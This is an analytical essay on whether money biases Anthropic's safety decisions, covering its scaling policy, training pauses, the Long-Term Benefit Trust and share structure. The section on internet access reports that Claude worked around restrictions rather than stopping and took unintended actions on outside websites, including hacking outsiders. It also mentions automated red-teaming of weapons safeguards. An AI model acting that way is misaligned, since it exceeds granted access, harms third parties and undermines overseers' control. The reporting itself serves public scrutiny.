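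Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It was blunter about competition in comments to the press. An executive told Time that making promises alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost quoted.

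Critics felt betrayed because they had trusted the old policy more than Anthropic's informal assurances. One critic recalls employees describing the policy as binding on more than a dozen occasions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that from now on there were "no commitments, only statements of intent", though he preferred this to pretending that the old system worked. An Anthropic employee who defended the revision pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

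Anthropic still promises to delay, but only in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models can make the same argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. If a careless rival is close behind, which may be the most likely situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing".

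This arrangement follows closely from the race-to-the-top strategy, so an unbiased believer in that strategy might have written it. It would also suit a biased company, because Anthropic itself decides whether it has a significant lead, and it acknowledges in the policy that it often won't have enough information to tell.

Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had "not yet arisen". This means it withdrew the promise before keeping it had become very expensive. Announcing the withdrawal was more honest than breaking the promise later. But a binding promise is meant to hold when circumstances change, and outsiders will never learn whether Anthropic would have kept this one.

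Not every revision made the policy weaker. Since 2026 it has required Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, some with outside review, and a list of safety goals. Anthropic met one of those goals in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. The goal was to build an automated system that finds ways around Claude's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who search for them to earn rewards. Meeting it took money and staff but did not require the company to hold back a model.

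In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold requires progress to be about twice as fast as before. Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help. This makes some sense because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

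Yet Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its listing in November, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). If Anthropic bent its rules whenever they became awkward, it would have waited until after the listing.

### Internet access and cryptography

In a smaller decision that autumn, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic suspended access even though it called the effects minimal.

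Anthropic lost no sales directly. Its engineers now have to simulate the internet for tests that need it, which takes time and may make the results less realistic. The company had a clear commercial reason to act, because it was about two weeks from filing its S-1 and another incident would have been embarrassing.

Anthropic's explanation of such incidents is more revealing than the suspension. According to Mowshowitz, the company told Congress that cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later withdrew the statement, and Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the matter better. A misconfiguration can explain how Claude could reach other people's computers, but not why it broke into them. Choosing the comforting explanation first is consistent with motivated reasoning,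 though a hurried lawyer or press officer could have made the same mistake.

In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. Both companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

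Money does not explain this response well, because stopping one line of research would have cost Anthropic very little. Prestige may have mattered more, as might the belief that others would find the same weaknesses anyway. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made a version of that argument when she opposed slowing the research. The NSA also has its own interests, since it may want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. Still, Amodei had spent the autumn asking for more government control over the pace of AI, so critics can reasonably ask why Anthropic did not announce a pause when part of the government requested one.

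### Two pauses in training

OpenAI had shown a few weeks earlier that a leading company can stop training and stay in business. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August. It kept selling its existing models during both pauses and released a new flagship in mid-November.

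The September pause lasted 11 days. It shows that a company can survive a short stop, but it is little evidence about a six-month stop, which would give customers time to move to a rival. OpenAI also had little choice but to pause, because it needed to find out how its model had reached the internet. Still, the pause weakens any claim that competition makes stopping impossible.

Anthropic's own delay was longer. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident prompted the decision. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of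 advanced AI models to improve safety*, described it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A delay in training is stricter than a delay in release because it also prevents Anthropic's own staff from using the model.

The cost of the delay is hard to estimate before the model goes on sale. In the earlier example, a new model brought in $3.4 billion in its first three months, so a six-week delay would postpone about half of that. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that build and run its models. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. These transfers may slow development for longer than the delay, and they take effect immediately, unlike a public promise.

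The decision did not fit well with Anthropic's earlier argument. In June, according to Quartz, it had said that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without starting the wider discussion that was needed. Five months later it delayed a training run alone, with no sign that its rivals would wait.

Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's decision. The company had just raised more than $100 billion, so it could hardly have been better able to afford it. Its reputation among safety researchers was also suffering. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and days earlier a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Better security also protects the company's most valuable property from theft.

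Some critics see the delay as part of the race. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), published the day before Amodei's announcement, argues that Anthropic intends to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, spend its lead on alignment research, and then continue to something far more powerful. A company with this plan would pause occasionally but never be willing to stop. CA23 also expects that Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month to spend, which would leave little time for the research.

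### How much the decisions reveal

Most of Anthropic's costly decisions did not affect training:

| Decision | Estimated cost | What Anthropic restricted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Claude, 2022 | Unknown, perhaps an early lead in chatbots | Release |
| Chinese-owned companies, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Customers |
| Mythos, 2026 | Much of a lead of several months | Release |
| Pentagon terms, 2026 | $200 million contract, with billions at risk | Uses |
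| Live internet access, 2026 | Slower and less realistic tests | Testing |
| Next-generation model, 2026 | At least six weeks | Training |

Anthropic's restraint with customers is some evidence of how it will make decisions about training, because the same people decide both. Leaders who will risk billions to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons probably care about the deaths their next model might cause, so simple greed is an unconvincing explanation of their behavior.

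These two decisions are much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because neither depended on an ambiguous test of Claude's intentions. Anthropic can look up who owns a company, and the Pentagon told Anthropic plainly what it wanted. Anthropic can also replace a lost customer more easily than it can regain a lost lead over its competitors. It may be willing to give up revenue and still misjudge ambiguous safety evidence in its own favor.

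The sample is far from random, because Amodei picked decisions that made Anthropic look good and Calvin picked ones that worried him. Mowshowitz, who compared the two lists, accepted that Amodei's examples had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought that other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. Amodei replied that the first four items on Calvin's list, including large computing deals and heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, were ordinary business from before his own call for a slower pace. That is a fair point about consistency over time, but if financial incentives did bias Anthropic's judgment, they would do so mostly in ordinary business decisions.

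Outsiders also see only the decisions that became public, which rarely include launches that went ahead over a researcher's objections or models that Anthropic quietly abandoned. A better sample would include every major model, with the date it was ready to sell, any objections from safety staff, how those were handled, and the release date. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could compile this list if the company let them.

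Some decisions would still be stronger evidence than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unbiased company would refuse the Pentagon's terms 50% of the time and a biased one 40% of the time. An observer who starts with even odds that Anthropic is unbiased should then raise that chance only to 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9) after a refusal. If the figures for a six-week training delay without an incident are 50% and 20%, the delay alone would raise the chance from 50% to 71%. If an unbiased company would silently drop a promise to prepare its finances for a pause 20% of the time, and a biased one 50%, dropping the promise would lower the chance from 50% to 29%. The delay and the dropped promise together would leave the chance at 50%.

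Different numbers would give a different answer, but people who disagree about Anthropic's bias should spend more time on those two decisions than on the Pentagon. They will have another to consider in January, when Amodei has to decide whether Anthropic has made enough progress to start training. By then the publicity will have faded and rivals will have had six more weeks to catch up, so an extension would cost more than the original delay. Employees will also be watching the share price, because they can sell more of their shares that month.

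## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and who can overrule it

When Amodei makes that decision in January, he will answer to a board of directors that can overrule or dismiss him. A group of outsiders called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees own no shares in Anthropic. The Trust is the company's main institutional response to the charge that money biases its judgment. How well it answers that charge depends on whether the trustees can prevail over large shareholders.

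### The design of 2023

When Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, it acknowledged that directors of an ordinary corporation have incentives to put shareholders first. Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining with the company, but the general public has no contract with an AI developer and cannot charge it for the risks it creates.

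Becoming a public benefit corporation let Anthropic's directors weigh the public interest but gave them no personal reason to do so. Anthropic created the Trust to supply that reason. Anthropic issued Class T shares, which carry almost no claim on profits but let the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The trustees would start with one of the five board seats and gain a second and third as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years, regardless of how much it raised.

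*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the legal details, which they drafted as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The Trust exists for a purpose that matches Anthropic's own, whereas most trusts exist to benefit particular people, who can complain to a court if the trustees neglect them. The company picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms, but they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive first.

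Anthropic had extreme events in mind for the Trust and did not expect the trustees to get involved in ordinary commercial decisions. It said the Trust could make sure that leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, instead of putting "being the first to market above all other objectives". The designers were therefore thinking about decisions on pace from the start. But the trustees cannot make those decisions themselves, and can only choose directors who oversee the executives who do.

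### Who can enforce the duty to the public

Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance shareholders' returns against the public interest, but under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce it. In a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone who fears Anthropic's next model therefore can't bring such a case unless she owns that much stock, alone or together with other shareholders who join her.

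She would probably lose. Delaware law protects directors who strike this balance if they are informed and disinterested, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved the decision. Owning shares does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A Delaware court would therefore normally treat a founder with $20 billion of shares as disinterested when he votes on releasing a model, even though he plainly has a conflict by the everyday definition.

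The duty therefore protects cautious directors from angry investors more than it restrains reckless directors. If the board gave up $3 billion of sales for safety, it could cite the duty in court. A shareholder who sued over a model released too early would have to show that no sensible person could have approved the release.

According to Morley and colleagues, the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trustees' legal duties. Someone must have this power because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could enforce those duties. The power seems to matter only if trustees break the Trust's rules, but it again belongs to people with a financial interest in Anthropic.

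### A late and short-lived majority

In spring 2024 the Trust had the right to elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two in July and three in November. Anthropic did not announce a Trust-appointed majority until 14 April 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. This met the four-year deadline but came about 17 months after the scheduled November 2024 date.

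By April the board had seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists four directors as chosen by the Trust: Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, the former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell, and Jay Kreps, who runs a software company. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, so loops worked it out by elimination. The Trust's majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps resigned on 22 May, presumably over a conflict of interest. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by shareholders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

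Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. Kreps's seat was still empty when Anthropic filed its S-1 in late October, so for five months Dario Amodei held the tie-breaking vote even though the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the Trust's influence in 2026, asked whether it really elected a majority and answered "Kinda." The trustees were partly responsible for the delay, since they could have filled the seat.

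The Trust has also struggled to keep its own five seats filled. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, left four months later for the US government's AI Safety Institute. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both ran nonprofits, have also left. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, is the only one of the original five who remains.

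*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other current trustees as Stubbs; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The fifth seat has been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

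Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, but Cuéllar's move shows them that the role may lead to a senior job at the company, which pays its staff partly in shares. That prospect could weaken their independence by giving them a reason to please Anthropic's executives. The move isn't evidence that Cuéllar did badly as a trustee, but requiring former trustees to wait a few years before working for Anthropic would remove this incentive.

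None of the four trustees is an alignment researcher. Kingston thought that the Trust covered foreign policy and economic disruption better than the danger of losing control of AI, although Bernanke has endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about that danger. Mowshowitz similarly called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This is a weakness when the evidence is ambiguous, because even honest trustees can add little to Anthropic's judgment without expertise in alignment, particularly if Anthropic supplies all the evidence.

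### What the trustees are told

According to Morley and colleagues, Trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

By 2024 Anthropic had also promised to send the trustees some information without being asked. It would promptly send them the results of the tests for each safety level, and every quarter it would report on how well it was following its Responsible Scaling Policy. The officer in charge of the policy would tell them about any serious failure without waiting for the quarterly report.

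The company must notify the Trust before certain major steps. Under an earlier charter, it had to give five days' notice before a sale or transfer of shares carrying at least half the votes. loops gives another example, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and assumes that the notice is meant to let the Trust's directors object. Neither example covers the usual decision about pace, in which Anthropic trains a model and sells access to it.

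The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release of Mythos, which is the best public sign that they have influenced a decision about pace. But the company's leaders may have wanted to restrict Mythos anyway. Better evidence would be the outcome of a case where the trustees advised a delay that the leaders opposed, if there has been one.

Explaining decisions to trustees who own no shares could improve executives' reasoning, but only if the trustees are well informed. All four trustees have other careers and get most of their information from the company. The outside evaluators now working at Anthropic could help if they reported directly to the trustees.

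### Five classes of shares

Anthropic reorganized control of the company for its listing. Only one of the five classes of shares is for sale to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Anthropic described all five on the cover of its S-1, and the other details in this table come from later accounts of the filing.

| Who | Shares | Powers | Limits |
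| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Trust | Class T | Elects and removes most directors, currently four of seven | No say in daily management, strategy or general shareholder votes |
| The seven co-founders, through the Founder LLC | Class F | 50.1% of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors | Cannot elect or remove the Trust's directors directly |
| Other employees | Class E | Vote on a few matters, including disputes over one of the Trust's directors | No general vote through this class |
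| Public investors | Class A | One vote per share, plus a share of any profits | Cannot outvote the founders if most of them agree |
| Strategic partners | Class N | A share of any profits | No vote, except where the law requires one |
| The board | None as a body | Oversees the company and can replace the chief executive | Its members answer to those who elected them |

Earlier in 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders would get extra votes for the first time, to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

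The Founder LLC has a single Class F share, which keeps 50.1% of the vote even when Anthropic issues more ordinary shares (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders vote it as a group, so no single founder controls the company. If most of them cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, which would leave the decision to investors when the founders were divided.

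One of the Trust's four directors is a "designated" director, according to ifeng's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. When the trustees nominate someone for that seat, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees.

This check greatly weakens the majority. The trustees can fill three seats as they like, and the founders can fill three. If the nominating committee objects, the employees decide who gets the seventh seat.

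Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq usually requires such committees to be independent but exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because the Trust elects most of the board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* carries the Reuters report on this). The Trust's power therefore allows a founder to serve on the committee that can challenge the Trust's choices.

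### Who can amend or end the Trust

The rules for changing the Trust were hard to establish even before the listing. Morley and colleagues described three routes:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board.
- A large enough supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

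Anthropic called the last route a "failsafe", in case its experiment went wrong. The required supermajority would grow as the Trust became more powerful.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety practices, focused his criticism on the failsafe in a 2024 post titled "Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless". Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the supermajority, who held the votes or the text of the Trust's rules. He argued that shareholders would not even need to use the failsafe, because trustees who knew they could lose their authority might avoid offending them. He thought publishing the percentage would do Anthropic very little harm unless the number was embarrassing.

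He then obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and reported its voting thresholds in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. The threshold usually cited is 85%. He found no hidden weakness and considered this slightly good news, but said his concerns still stood in some form. An 85% rule would have given the Trust some real protection, because any group with more than 15% of the relevant votes could have blocked a move against it. Amazon and Google could not have voted, since they held no voting shares.

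The charter had changed by September 2026, and loops found nothing in the new version that let shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the Trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to dissolve the Trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. In late October, days before the S-1, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the Trust's rules as undisclosed.

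The listing moved the power to overrule the Trust from shareholders in general toward insiders. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the S-1, the founders and employees can together overrule it. They may not need to abolish the Trust to do so, because the founders elect three of the seven directors and an employee vote can determine a fourth, which makes a majority.

Neither Mowshowitz's summary nor the ifeng account gives the size of the majority that employees would need. The size would matter a lot in a mild disagreement but hardly at all in a crisis. If each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees had one vote, a simple majority would require 2,651 votes, two-thirds would require 3,534, and 85% would require 4,505. About 91% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, so an equally united staff at Anthropic would meet any of these thresholds.

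Outside investors, by contrast, probably cannot overrule the Trust without the founders' help. If the old 85% rule still applied and counted the Founder LLC's votes, all the other shareholders together would have only 49.9%. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of everyone else's votes. Investors used to be the main threat to the Trust, but now they could at most help the founders overrule it.

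### A disputed delay

*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) asks who can say no when Anthropic's financial interests conflict with its mission. Suppose a new model is ready in 2027 and would bring in $3.4 billion in its first three months. Every board seat is full. The four directors chosen by the Trust find the safety test results worrying and want to wait three months. Dario Amodei, one of the three directors elected by the founders, thinks the results are good enough, and all three vote to release the model.

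The dispute has to reach the board before anyone can vote on it. The company's managers run the tests, write the summaries and decide which results look routine. If they sincerely misread an ambiguous result, the directors may never learn that it was open to dispute. The board's safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, could ask for the raw results. The trustees could too, but they would have to know which results to ask for.

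If the vote takes place, the delay passes four to three, but only if all four of the Trust's directors support it. If each of them independently has an 80% chance of supporting a justified delay, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. A majority of one therefore gives much less protection than it seems to, unless some of the founders' directors can also be persuaded.

A vacancy would be worse, because with only three directors from the Trust, the vote would be tied. Under the charter that applied before the listing, Amodei could have broken the tie, but only if he had no conflict of interest. Delaware law does not count his shares alone as a conflict.

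If the delay passes, Amodei has to accept it or risk dismissal. He can argue for another vote, try to win over one of the four directors, or threaten to resign. The Founder LLC can't remove any of the four. It could replace Razavi with someone more forceful, but that would not change the vote count.

The founders' best chance would come when the designated seat was next up for nomination. If the trustees wanted to keep a director who had voted for the delay, the nominating committee could refuse and let the employees decide. Many employees would have a strong financial interest in the result, but some would vote for the delay anyway, especially if they had seen the tests. This process could easily take longer than three months, so the delay might be over before the founders won.

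The trustees have the same problem with time if the first vote goes the other way. Suppose the designated director sides with Amodei, and the board votes four to three for release. The trustees could try to replace that director, but the committee could again call an employee vote. By the time the trustees had a new majority, millions of people might be using the model. If one of the Trust's other three directors had switched sides, the trustees could act at once, but they would still have to find a replacement, and the board would have to vote again before the launch.

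Whoever wins the first vote is therefore likely to get their way on a single model. The Trust is better suited to disputes that last for months, such as whether to begin a long training run or how much evidence the company should require before every release. Trustees who want to affect the pace of development would do well to settle these questions early, while no product is awaiting release.

Outside shareholders would have little formal say in this. A large shareholder could sue over the lost sales, but the directors could defend the delay under the public benefit duty. Shareholders could also sell their shares, and none of Anthropic's five share classes can prevent the market reaction that Roberto Tallarita expects when safety decisions are costly. A lower share price would hurt the employees who might have to vote on the designated director.

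### Shareholder pressure and the founders' own bias

The structure guards well against takeovers and shareholder revolts. Vonk (2026) writes in *Anthropic goes public* that investors "pay but don't decide". The protection will also outlast the founders. According to KSL, once most of them have gone and the Class F share no longer exists, the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so shareholders cannot use one meeting to replace all the directors they elect. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

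This answers part of the structural argument, because investors who object to costly caution do not have the votes to stop it. But they can refuse to buy new shares. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years as a public company asking investors for patience.

The structure does much less to address the personal argument. Critics most distrust the judgment of the seven founders, and the listing gave the founders more votes. The only people who can help them overrule the Trust are employees, who also own shares and have the same colleagues, news and hopes for the company. If working together every day for years can bias people as strongly as the research suggests, a staff vote is a poor check on the founders' judgment. It works better as a check on eccentric trustees, which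 may be why Anthropic wanted it.

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries more about insiders who override investors, and has argued for an investor "kill switch" that would end an arrangement that lets them do so. The old supermajority rule was a weak version of this. A kill switch would protect investors from foolish or self-serving insiders, including founders who used their votes to enrich themselves. It would also give the decision about an expensive pause to investors, who have the clearest financial interest in avoiding one.

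The drafters argue that some compromise was unavoidable. If nobody could overrule five unelected trustees, they say, investors would have been reluctant to provide money, and a badly designed Trust could have crippled the company for good. Morley and colleagues present the Trust as a modest experiment that had to remain adjustable, with protections that grew as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic said in 2023 that it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026), a podcast episode on the S-1, Frazier and Tallarita still discuss it as an experiment.

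That is a good argument for having some override, but a weaker one for giving the founders and their employees a central part in it. Anthropic could have asked a court, a panel of former trustees or a group of outside safety experts to settle disputes over the designated director. None of these would own shares, and each could stop a foolish trustee. Employees do know far more about Anthropic's models than a judge would, so the company could also have limited the vote to safety staff who were paid in cash, if it had any such staff.

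The trustees have useful powers even if they lose a direct confrontation. They can fill the empty seats, appoint a director who understands alignment, ask for test results, and resign together if the company ignores them. Investors, regulators and employees would find it hard to dismiss a public resignation by a former head of the Federal Reserve. But the threat of resigning works only if the trustees recognize a dangerous decision in time, and they can carry it out only once.

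The Trust and the founders' votes would work best together if the founders wanted to stop. If Amodei and three other founders decided that people could not build AI safely, outside shareholders could not outvote them, and the Trust's directors would probably support them. If the founders were the last to reach that conclusion, the trustees would need all four of their directors, and perhaps the employees.

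## Whether outside critics are biased too

Most people who say that money biases Anthropic's judgment also have something to lose if they are wrong. Good news about AI safety would be awkward for a writer whose book predicts human extinction, a charity whose donors pay it to prevent that extinction, or a researcher whose friends all expect the worst. If people tend to read ambiguous evidence in their own favor, Anthropic's critics do too, even when they are honest.

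People who disagree about Anthropic accept that outside critics can be biased too. In the online argument over whether Joe Carlsmith should take equity, a reader who wanted safety staff to refuse shares wrote that the influence of like-minded friends "also applies to AI pessimists". An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 called one long attack on the company "one-sided and uncharitable". Bass (2026), a commentator hostile to both Anthropic and the safety charities, made the harshest accusation, writing on X that the charities were "selling the problem, and then selling the solution to the problem".

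Critics have less money at stake than Anthropic's staff but may have more of their identity at stake. An engineer who decides that AI is too dangerous can leave with her vested shares and never need to work again. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for 20 years and then decides that it is not coming may lose his reputation, his donors and many of his friends, with no fortune to fall back on.

### The price of changing one's mind

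Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now warns that AI could escape human control. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) uses Hinton's admission that he was wrong about jobs to argue against "AI doomerism". A mistake about hospital jobs is very weak evidence about whether people can control a much more capable system. But critics who see an opponent use a concession this way have a good reason not to admit their next mistake.

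People may also weigh evidence to protect their standing in a group, which psychologists call identity-protective reasoning. For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a small table of numbers and asked what it showed. Some people's tables showed results for a skin cream. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who didn't use it. The users did worse, since 75% of them got better compared with 84% of the others, but many people conclude that the cream works because 223 is more than 107.

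Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned concealed handguns, and this time their answers varied with their politics. Among people with strong math skills, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics did not. Among people with weak math skills, the gap was 25 points.

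The finding that skill makes this bias worse is doubtful. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. If the finding does hold, Anthropic's researchers and its cleverest critics should both worry. A clever critic is probably no more prone to the bias than anyone else, but she shouldn't assume she is immune.

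People who have publicly predicted the end of the world do sometimes change their minds. Dorothy Martin predicted a great flood for December 1954. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025), which draws on unsealed archives, found that she recanted after the flood did not come and that her group soon broke up. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and colleagues, had reported roughly the opposite, that the group began recruiting with new enthusiasm. That study seemed to show that people who predict disaster become more convinced when it fails to arrive.

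Critics could make this easier for themselves by writing down in advance what would change their minds, as they ask Anthropic to do. They might say, for example, that they would lower their estimate of the danger if outside evaluators with full access found no hidden misbehavior in three successive models. The Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 did something similar by writing a list of events that would make them quit, including a severe or willful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy and the abolition of the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay.

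The employee kept the full list private, which makes it less useful to others. Another reader asked what would count as a violation if the 2026 rewrite of the policy did not. A critic would need a list specific enough to answer the same question.

### Critics who own part of Anthropic

Some of the best-known funders of AI safety work are not financially independent of Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, invested in the company's first funding round. He describes his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and he has given three reasons for it:

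- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not have stopped them.
- He gives away more when he is richer.
- The world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do well.

The last reason is that AI shares can act as insurance. Suppose a donor has $100 million and puts half of it into AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise tenfold and he has $550 million for safety research. If AI stalls, the shares lose half their value and he has $75 million, but the research is less urgent. The insurance fails if an AI accident frightens investors, because his shares would collapse just as the need for research grew.

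Critics ask why anyone who fears AI would invest in it. Tallinn accepts that this objection to his policy is fair under functional decision theory, which tells people to choose as though they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. One worried investor's refusal might have changed nothing, but if all of them had refused, Anthropic would have started without their endorsement. Tallinn thinks it would have raised the money anyway, though he allows that sympathetic investors may have helped it recruit its first staff. He still does not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest.

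His first reason is close to Anthropic's argument that others would build powerful AI if it didn't. Both arguments might be true, and both are convenient for whoever makes them.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who also worries about AI, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favor "in my thoughts and speech". His criticism is therefore easier to trust on this point than Tallinn's. But he also gave up money that he could have spent on safety research.

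Dustin Moskovitz's position is more complicated. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, created Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), one of the largest funders of AI safety work, but he also invested early in Anthropic and sat in on its board meetings without a vote. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), a repost of a New York Times article, quotes him as saying that the couple invested "to promote safety". He now worries that Anthropic and the rest of the industry are moving too fast for society to control.

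Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the couple moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Bass claims that the stake grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months. That growth is at least the right order of magnitude, because Anthropic's valuation rose nearly sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, although newly issued shares would have diluted the stake. The transfer removed the couple's selfish interest in the share price but left them with a charitable interest in it, as employees' pledges do.

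Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy and other safety plans.

### Charities that expect Anthropic's money

The founders' and employees' donation pledges could soon make Anthropic shares a leading source of money for AI safety groups. If the founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the groups would receive about $1.1 billion a year. By comparison, Coefficient Giving expects to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, and half of that is a single commitment to global health charities.

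In early 2026 a supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of giving that do the most good, argued that this money could weaken oversight of Anthropic without anyone intending it. The author compared the result to "Moloch", the blogger Scott Alexander's name for bad outcomes that nobody chose. The argument runs like this:

1. Effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top cause, so many of them went to work at AI companies.
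2. Some of those companies became enormously valuable and made their employees rich.
3. The employees will give much of their money to causes they believe in, including groups that evaluate their employer.
4. They will tend to prefer groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's business, such as model testers, to groups that want it to stop.
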